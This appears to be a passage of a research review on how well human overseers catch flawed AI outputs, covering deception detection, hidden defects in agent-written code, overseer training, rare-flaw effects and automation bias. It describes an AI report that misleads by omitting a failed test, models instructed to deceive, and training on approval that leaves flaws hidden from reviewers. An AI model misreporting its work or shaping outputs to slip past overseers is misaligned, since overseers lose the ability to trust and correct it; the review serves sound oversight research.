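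The experiment bears on what people learn from feedback, though it did not test whether they can detect lies. Pfründer and colleagues argue that participants did not simply pick up the cues from the classifier's responses, because the changes participants made matched what theories of deception predict. On this view, people already have a roughly correct idea of how lies and truths differ, even if they can't describe it when asked. That would help explain why teaching people about cues achieves so little, since much of it is not new to them and the cues remain weak.

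This conclusion is plausible but not certain, because all participants received feedback and there was no comparison group without it. In successful attempts, the classifier's confidence fell step by step, which suggests that people used its responses to refine their text. They may also have found weaknesses specific to this classifier, which would not necessarily help anyone recognise a lie.

### Ground truth for AI deception

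Researchers who study human lies usually know which statements are lies because they asked people to lie. Bogaard and colleagues had each speaker tell one true and one invented story, and chose speakers their assistants knew so they could verify the true stories.

Researchers can create known examples of AI deception by instructing a model to deceive. Recchia and colleagues did this for part of *FindTheFlaws*, where models had to argue for wrong answers. The instruction establishes that these arguments are meant to mislead, but they may not resemble deception that nobody asked for.

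Without such an instruction, a false answer is weak evidence of deception, because the model may have lacked the information or misread the question. Stronger evidence would show that the model could produce the right answer but gave a false one when that served some goal. For example, researchers could ask the same question in two settings, only one of which rewards a false answer. Asking the model to explain itself would not be conclusive, because the explanation might be false too.

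Factual accuracy is not enough either. Pfründer and colleagues note that, in practice, developers often treat honesty as accuracy, which overlooks deception through true statements. If an AI reports that a program passed nine tests but omits that it failed a tenth, every sentence is accurate, yet the report misleads the reader.

In most tests of overseers, the organiser only needs to record whether an output contains a false claim and whether it would mislead a competent reader, not whether the system intended to deceive. Catching a false claim prevents the same harm whether it was a lie or a mistake. Intent matters more when deciding how to respond, because a deceptive system may have hidden other problems that a single correction would not fix.

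### Checking what a statement claims

Levine describes an experiment at international airports in which security agents tried to find passengers whom researchers had planted. The agents received two weeks of training in one of two methods. Those who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the planted passengers, while those who questioned passengers about what they said caught about two-thirds. Levine does not report how many genuine passengers each group flagged, so part of the difference could reflect greater suspicion. But for suspicion alone to raise the rate from 3% to two-thirds, the agents would have had to flag a large share of all travellers.

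Questioning helps because it gives the listener something to check. Bogaard and colleagues likewise recommend interviews that draw out more detail or let investigators compare a statement with independent evidence. An overseer can check an AI's output in a similar way by opening a cited source, repeating a calculation or comparing a summary with the original. These checks don't depend on how the text sounds, and they work equally well for lies and mistakes.

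Asking the AI follow-up questions is less reliable. A human liar may struggle to invent consistent details on the spot, but a language model can produce them easily, so the overseer needs records that the model did not write. Checking also takes time, and a summary can omit the important fact even if a source confirms every sentence in it. A course could therefore teach overseers which claims to check first, where to find independent records and what a complete answer should contain. The airport result makes this approach promising, but none of these experiments tested it on AI outputs.

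## Errors of reasoning in AI-written text and code

Overseers can catch an invented quotation by opening the cited source, but they can't look up an error of reasoning, such as a program that mishandles an unusual case or an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. They also can't recognize these errors by appearance, as they can a sixth finger in a portrait, because "less than or equal to" may be right in one program and wrong in another, depending on what the program is for. To find such an error, an overseer has to know the subject well enough to suspect a particular step, and then run a check that would give a different result if that step were wrong.

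*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion for the function, a line of code that raises an error when a program's result is wrong. Whenever the function returns "true", the assertion searches the list for a pair that is close enough. To avoid comparing a number with itself, it skips pairs with equal values, when it should skip a pair only if both numbers come from the same position in the list.

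The assertion looks reasonable and works on any list without repeated numbers, but it fails on the list 2, 2 and 9 with a threshold of 1. The correct answer is "true" because the two 2s are zero apart. The assertion skips them, finds no other close pair and raises an error. A programmer who doesn't think to test a repeated number is unlikely to notice the flaw.

Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, about half of them wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised 49% of the wrong ones. Counting "wrong" judgements as flags gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3, so the programmers were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones and reluctant to flag. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and wrong assertions.

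Adding a plain-English explanation did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with explanations that misdescribed the assertion than with exact explanations, and more confident than with no explanation. Ten developers who thought aloud often compared each part of an assertion with the matching part of the function's description. This comparison can confirm that nothing is missing without revealing that one part fails on a repeated number.

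### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed programmers through the whole process of checking and correcting code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on request, to build six small functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task. The researchers had planted a defect in the code for each of the other two tasks, and only one of these defects made the supplied tests fail.

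Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. They saw the results for their three first-round solutions before starting the second round.

One task was to add up the charges on each member's account. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. Suppose an overseer tries three tests:

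| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Only the refund exposes this defect, though testing a cancelled charge is also sensible because a program could easily mishandle one. After testing the refund, the overseer has to notice that $40 is the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code closely could also reveal the problem.

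Across all the tasks, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The researchers recorded how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
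| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, including one per round by another route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 of the 71 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. People checked about as often in the second round, but more of their checks could expose the defect, and they interpreted the results better. In the first round, participants failed to recognise the defect in four of the 15 attempts that produced revealing evidence, compared with one of 20 in the second. After allowing for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

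Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts that left a hidden defect in place. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed after they saw their first-round results, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made their checking seem more thorough. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

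Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable program. That program merged overlapping classes, but it also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became one. To find this defect, a programmer has to think of testing back-to-back classes. Average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Employers choosing overseers for code should therefore give programming skill more weight than familiarity with AI tools.

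### Feedback, practice or expecting a trap

The experiment can't establish whether feedback caused the rise from 28% to 51%, because every participant had both practised on three tasks and seen their results before the second round. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set does not explain the improvement, but greater familiarity with the agent and the tasks might.

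The results may also have changed what participants expected. One learned of a failure in the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully in the second. A third of the tasks had hidden defects, and each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so an alert person could have guessed when the next defect would appear. Neither clue would be available at work. A clearer experiment would withhold the results from a random half of the participants. It would also count how often people damaged correct code while trying to repair it, the equivalent of a false alarm, which Dissanayake and colleagues do not report.

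Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people check more closely for a short time and that a single success restores their trust.

That explanation fits only part of the result. Before a visible failure in the same round, participants fixed about 39% of hidden defects. If extra care simply wore off, their success should have returned to about that level instead of dropping to 9%. Only six people had a correct task in between, so a few weak programmers could have produced much of the drop. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the finding only suggestive.

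### Training peer reviewers with planted errors

The clearest trial of training people to find errors of reasoning studied peer reviewers, who judge whether a scientific paper's methods support its conclusions, and did not involve AI. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. They randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both courses covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

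Reviewers received one paper before the training and two afterwards, and knew that all three were part of a study. On the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. These are the averages for the other two:

| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months after training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
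| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Schroter and colleagues found that training helped reviewers find up to one more error on the second paper, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. On the third paper, the trained reviewers' advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for their first results and for multiple comparisons.

The gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved more between the second and third papers, not because trained reviewers got worse. The untrained reviewers may have learned from reviewing the earlier papers. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and untrained reviewers 2.7. These figures appear to come from the same third paper, with both trained groups combined. The difference of 0.55 has a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.90,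 so a small benefit may well have lasted, although Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

Training also made reviewers more likely to reject a paper. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Every paper was badly flawed, so rejection was the right verdict, but the trial could not measure false alarms. The researchers counted how many planted errors each reviewer found. A reviewer who makes more criticisms will tend to include more of these errors, so part of the gain from training could reflect greater readiness to criticise.

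The count may also understate how many errors reviewers could find, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. An overseer who only has to approve or reject an output could reasonably do the same, but one who has to correct it needs to find every error.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. Reviewers of any medical trial would normally check randomisation, but spotting an error about context may require knowledge of other research.

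### Trained doctors and wrong AI advice

Several recent trials tested trained doctors on AI mistakes but did not test the training itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors.

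Doctors with error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

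Even after 20 hours of training, these doctors lost 14 points when given wrong advice. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have lost more, because everyone had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 of its doctors had received AI training. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after training.

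A warning about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a coloured traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three other AI models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light showed them where to look, so they may not have become better at finding errors without it.

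### General warnings and lessons about AI

General warnings give people less information. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 AI answers to everyday questions. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half the participants saw a warning beside every answer that it might be inaccurate.

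The notice lowered ratings of false answers without significantly lowering ratings of true ones. Suspicion alone would normally lower both, so the notice may have made people think harder about each answer. But the effect was small, and people still rated the subtle fabrications as more accurate than the obvious ones.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year secondary students to a control group or a group that read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. They followed the wrong advice 52% of the time. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text did not significantly reduce this figure and made students ignore more of the correct advice. In signal detection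 terms, false alarms rose without a clear rise in hits, so the text seems to have made students more suspicious of the advice without making them better at judging it.

The students had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but knowing this does not help anyone find the mistake in a particular puzzle. Descriptions of typical faults worked for some AI-generated images because the same faults appeared in many of them. The faulty assertion, the missing refund and the merged classes share no such pattern.

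### Teaching a way to check

The alternative is to teach people a procedure for checking. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a French school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how language models work and fail. They also practised checking whether a prompt suited the task, whether the answer met the goal and whether they needed to ask again. Two days later, they took a test of six science problems. The practice tasks had come from other subjects.

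For each problem, pupils received a suggested prompt for the AI. Half the prompts left out important information, which tended to produce poor answers. Pupils who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. The two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better.

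These results suggest that workshop pupils were better at telling good answers from poor ones, rather than more suspicious of all answers, but the comparison is weaker than in a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so differences between classes could explain part of the gap. Twenty-seven pupils who took the workshop missed the test, and the analysis covered 76 workshop pupils and 40 others. The poor answers were also mostly vague or incomplete because their prompts were vague or incomplete. An overseer who has learned to spot an answer that doesn't address the question may still miss a wrong step in one that does.

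People who resist AI errors without training also seem to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the AI's answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those it misled least tended to work this way, while those it misled most kept going back to the chatbot's answers. More capable people may simply work this way, so teaching others to copy them might not have the same effect.

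Checklists do not always improve reviews. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) compared people who inspected code with a checklist and people who read it however they liked. Neither group found more defects, spent less effort or raised fewer false alarms. Cochrane also found that emails reminding peer reviewers to use reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their research.

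A more structured tool had better results. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained to use an online tool identified inadequate reporting in papers on randomised trials more accurately than journals' usual review process. The tool took them through the items that such a paper should report. A list like this helps reviewers notice omissions, but someone has to know in advance what a complete paper contains. The tool was also built only to check reporting, while journal review has many other purposes, so the tool's advantage may not extend to errors of reasoning.

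In the coding experiment, participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 attempts, so telling them to check more would have changed little. They more often needed help choosing a check that could expose a defect. A course could teach programmers to write, for each requirement, an input that would produce a wrong answer if the program broke that requirement. In the billing task, the $40 refund is such an input. The programmer should work out the expected total before running the code, because five participants produced evidence of a defect and did not recognise it.

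The same method could work for written arguments. Suppose an AI concludes that a training course reduced accidents, on the evidence that accidents fell by 20% afterwards. An overseer could ask what else might have caused the fall, and check whether accidents also fell at sites without the course. The overseer needs to know the subject as well as the procedure to think of this comparison and find the figures.

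No trial described here randomly assigned people to learn such a procedure and then compared them with untrained people on errors made by a current AI model. None directly compared teaching such a procedure with teaching people what errors look like. The only trial that tested people several months after training took place more than 20 years ago and used scientific papers with planted errors. The French pupils took their test after two days, mostly with GPT-4o mini, and the programmers did both rounds in one session with planted defects. The doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1 worked with the newest model in these trials, but all of them had already received AI training. Researchers have therefore barely tested whether training produces lasting gains in finding the reasoning errors of current AI systems.

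## Rare flaws, fatigue and reliance on the machine

In these experiments, about half or more of the programmers' and doctors' tasks contained a flaw. At work, an overseer may encounter a flaw in only one of every hundred outputs, late in a long shift, from a system that is nearly always right. Someone who does well on a test can miss many more flaws under those conditions, even if they are still just as able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

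### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rarity mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in the miss rate is called the low-prevalence effect.

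Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same when 20 people searched grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds for a tool. The researchers told them how common tools would be and warned them not to slip into answering "no tool" automatically. Half of the participants also had a key that reversed their previous answer. The last column gives their misses after corrections, and the other figures come from the people without the key:

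| Displays with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c | Misses with a correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.98 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 10% |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group averages, and they are rough because there were few false alarms. Even so, d′ hardly changes while misses triple.

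The effect can be larger when the task is harder. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because rarity had biased them all towards calling cells healthy.

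### Stricter standards, shorter searches and hasty answers

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that people miss rare targets both because they want more evidence before calling an item a target and because they stop looking sooner. As targets became rarer, d′ stayed the same.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a stricter criterion for reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Rarity had no reliable effect on d′, the measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Professional searchers did not differ detectably from novices.

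Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate the two causes, because a person who stops looking early also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for a target. Earlier eye-tracking studies found that people often never look at the rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to reject it than they would a common one. In another experiment, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, which requires no cut-off, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned in a later experiment, where people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

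Some misses are slips, in which people see the target but press the wrong key. In Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition, people who had a key for correcting their answers at first missed 27% of the tools, then reversed enough answers to bring this down to 10%, so most of their misses were slips. But they were answering in under three seconds, and in other experiments, making people wait before answering did not remove the effect of rarity. An overseer who clicks through dozens of requests from a coding agent might approve one by reflex, and would benefit from an undo button, but this is unlikely for an overseer who reads a medical note for ten minutes.

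### The best cut-off when flaws are rare

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. In the simple signal detection model, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × F/M] / d′

where p is the base rate, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ is the reverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion.

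Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and wants to be right as often as possible, so both kinds of error count equally. If half the outputs are flawed, c is ln(1)/2, or 0, and the overseer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the flaws. If 1% are flawed, c is ln(99)/2, or 2.30, and the overseer catches Φ(−1.30), or about 10%.

| In 10,000 outputs | Half flawed, errors cost the same | 1% flawed, errors cost the same | 1% flawed, a miss costs 99 times as much |
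|---|---|---|---|
| Best c | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Flaws caught | 84% | 10% | 84% |
| Flaws missed | 793 | 90 | 16 |
| False alarms | 793 | 5 | 1,571 |

With the strict cut-off, the overseer makes 95 errors in 10,000 outputs, only five fewer than someone who passes everything unread. Rewarding overseers for percent correct therefore encourages them to pass nearly everything.

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity of flaws, and the best cut-off returns to 0. The strict cut-off would then do as much harm as about 8,900 false alarms, and the lenient one as much as about 3,100. With the lenient cut-off, the employer still has to pay somebody to check 1,571 false alarms to catch 84 flaws.

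If an overseer catches 84% of flaws on a balanced test but only 10% at work, the employer should check the false-alarm rate before concluding that the overseer has lost skill. If that rate has fallen from 16% to 0.05%, d′ is still 2, which means the overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones as well as before and needs different instructions or incentives. If the hit rate has fallen but the false-alarm rate has not, discrimination has got worse.

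### Bursts of targets and planted threats

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower answers and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. False alarms rose too, as they would if searchers had lowered their cut-off for reporting a target.

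Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result among airport screeners, who searched several sets of bags, only one of which contained many banned objects. Their detection improved with that set, and the improvement lasted when banned objects became rare again. That set came fourth, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Feedback alone can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards a stricter criterion when they learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category as examples of it become rarer. An overseer who rarely sees a serious flaw, and never learns whether earlier verdicts were right, might similarly start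 flagging trivial flaws.

In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues showed that the mix of items that carry feedback affects which errors people make. A third of the images had known answers and gave feedback. In the rest, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the feedback images had the same proportion, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, although the images without feedback were no different.

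Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets through the work instead of presenting them in a burst. The two methods worked about equally well. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students who searched for a T or an O, planted targets raised the hit rate on real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Becker and colleagues conclude that discrimination improved. But false alarms were so rare in most of these experiments that a modest change in the cut-off for reporting a target would hardly have shown up in them.

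The eye tracking suggests why the planted targets helped. People looked first at items resembling the most frequently planted target, though they did not examine more items. In another experiment, planting targets did not help people find a kind of target that was never planted. An employer who plants only invented citations may therefore not help overseers notice missing drug allergies. The frequency of each kind of flaw also seems to matter separately. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

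These experiments also planted many targets. In the first, Becker and colleagues added 50 to 250 displays, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% from a base rate of 1%, an employer would have to add 32 flawed outputs to every 100 real ones. If one output in 20 were a planted flaw, the share would rise only to about 6%.

Airports already plant targets through threat image projection, which many countries require. Software inserts the image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and a screener who detects it learns at once that it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues describe training and monitoring as the main uses so far, and treat better detection of real threats as a possibility. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that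 inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### Long hours and wandering minds

The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare events the longer they keep watch. It is separate from the low-prevalence effect, which does not depend on tiredness. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants searched for the rarest targets at the start of an 80-minute session and half at the end, and the order made no systematic difference. They had regular breaks, however, so the result may not apply to a full working day.

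Boredom may connect the two problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained much of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole effect.

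Even that may be too strong, because participants reported their thoughts after answering, and someone who has just found a T has good reason to say they were paying attention. On displays without a T to find, the two groups did not clearly differ in how often their minds wandered. When targets were rare, nine-tenths of the displays were of this kind.

People who supervise AI agents face a similar monotony because the agents repeatedly ask permission to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It recommends rotating overseers and training them to notice signs of fatigue. These proposals are reasonable but untested. Shorter shifts might prevent some of the decline over time, but an overseer who expects flaws to be rare will demand more evidence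 before flagging one, even at the start of a shift.

An employer could find out which problem it has by spreading planted errors evenly over the shift. If d′ is lower in the last hour than in the first, shorter shifts are worth trying. Detecting a drop in the hit rate from 80% to 65% with reasonable reliability requires about 140 planted errors in each of those two hours, so most employers would have to pool results from many overseers and days.

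### Deference to a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's output because a machine produced it, even when the output is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy declined significantly, whatever their level of experience.

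A decline like this does not prove that the radiologists relied on the AI too much. Anyone who gives useful advice some weight will sometimes be misled by it, and may still do better overall. Automation bias is deference beyond what the system's accuracy and the harm from each kind of error justify. The cut-off formula gives the reasonable level of deference. If an AI is right 90% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, an overseer with a d′ of 2 who uses the best cut-off will catch only 46% of the AI's mistakes.

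The trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan has a related weakness. Its 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help the other group got from right advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The experiment with Greek teachers isolates the bias better, because only the supposed source of the grade varied. In that experiment, the bias appeared only when the grade was too harsh.

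More accurate systems make errors rarer and so harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking outputs can therefore rise as AI improves. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises. Suppose an AI improves from 90% to 99% correct, and an overseer with a d′ of 2 keeps adjusting the cut-off for flagging outputs to be right as often as possible. In 10,000 outputs, the number of flaws falls from 1,000 to 100, and the number the overseer misses falls from about 540 to 90. The public is still much safer, but the improvement is sixfold instead of tenfold, because the overseer now catches only about 10% of the flaws, down from about 46%.

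An increase in volume can cancel the gain from a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

### Warnings about overreliance

The EDPS suggests that showing the AI's confidence and training radiologists in its strengths and limitations may reduce automation bias. The trials with doctors and students support giving information about the particular case, such as a traffic light beside each recommendation, rather than general lessons about AI. Fleck and Mitroff's warning against answering automatically did not prevent the low-prevalence effect either, though they had no unwarned group for comparison.

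A general warning may also become less effective as overseers see more correct outputs, much as the programmers' extra care after a visible failure seemed to end with their next success. A traffic light appears with each recommendation, but overseers may check a wrong recommendation less carefully if its light is green.

### Skills that overseers no longer practise

Reviewers can miss more flaws when flaws are rare or when they defer to the AI, even if their ability to spot flaws is unchanged. Long use of AI might also erode that ability. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as a system does more, but they still have to take over in the cases it cannot handle.

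Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents. They cite studies that report weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill among people who use AI for a long time. Developers also told researchers that they felt distant from code they had not written and struggled to fix even simple problems in it.

These findings justify looking for lasting harm, but not all of them establish it. A developer who does not know a piece of code may find its bugs hard to fix without having become a worse programmer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between brain areas. That could be because they were doing less of the work at the time, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone can write or spot a mistake. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test how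 well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who kept working unaided.

In the experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code, people with more experience of using AI agents did no worse than others. This is only weak evidence against a loss of skill, because the experiment was small and the experienced users may have been better programmers to begin with.

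Beginners may be at greater risk than experts, because they might never learn the skill. If an AI handles the routine cases, a trainee may see only the unusual ones, without having learned what an ordinary case looks like. That could slow their learning, as practising only on difficult X-rays seems to have slowed the novices who looked for broken hips.

An employer can guard against both problems by having people do some routine cases alone and giving them feedback afterwards. It can also check whether d′ is falling by giving each overseer an unaided test once or twice a year, with the same proportion of flawed items and the same difficulty each time. A single overseer's results will be too noisy to reveal a small decline, but the average across a department may show one.

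## Outputs shaped by overseers' approval

Unlike fingerprints, AI outputs can change in response to the verdicts of the people who examine them, because developers often train AI systems on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This makes flaws rarer only if the raters notice them, because the training rewards a flawed output that looks sound as much as one that is sound.

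This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. An employer can even cause it without training anything, by trying several products and keeping the one whose outputs its overseers flag least.

### A model with two kinds of flaw

Suppose an AI produces 100 flawed outputs. Half have visible flaws, which the overseer catches 80% of the time, and half have hidden flaws, which the overseer catches 10% of the time. The overseer catches 40 visible flaws and 5 hidden ones, or 45% in all. Of the 55 outputs that pass, 45 (82%) have hidden flaws.

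Suppose the developer trains the AI on these verdicts, and the flaws in the next batch have the same mix of kinds as those the overseer missed. The same overseer would catch only about 23% of them, even though their ability to spot each kind hasn't changed. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, the overseer's measured d′ would fall from about 1.2 to 0.5.

The right-hand column shows an overseer who has taken a course and now catches 95% of the visible kind:

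| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught in the first batch | 45% | 52.5% |
| Flaws passed, out of 100 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Hidden share of the flaws passed | 82% | 95% |
| Flaws caught in a new batch with that mix | 23% | 14% |
| Flaws passed in the new batch, if rejected flaws disappear | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Flaws passed in the new batch, if it again has 100 flaws | 77 | 86 |

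Overseers who take the course miss fewer flaws in the first batch, but the flaws they still miss are harder to see. In the new batch, the course raises the share of flaws they catch by less than one percentage point, since an overseer who had never taken it would also catch almost 14%.

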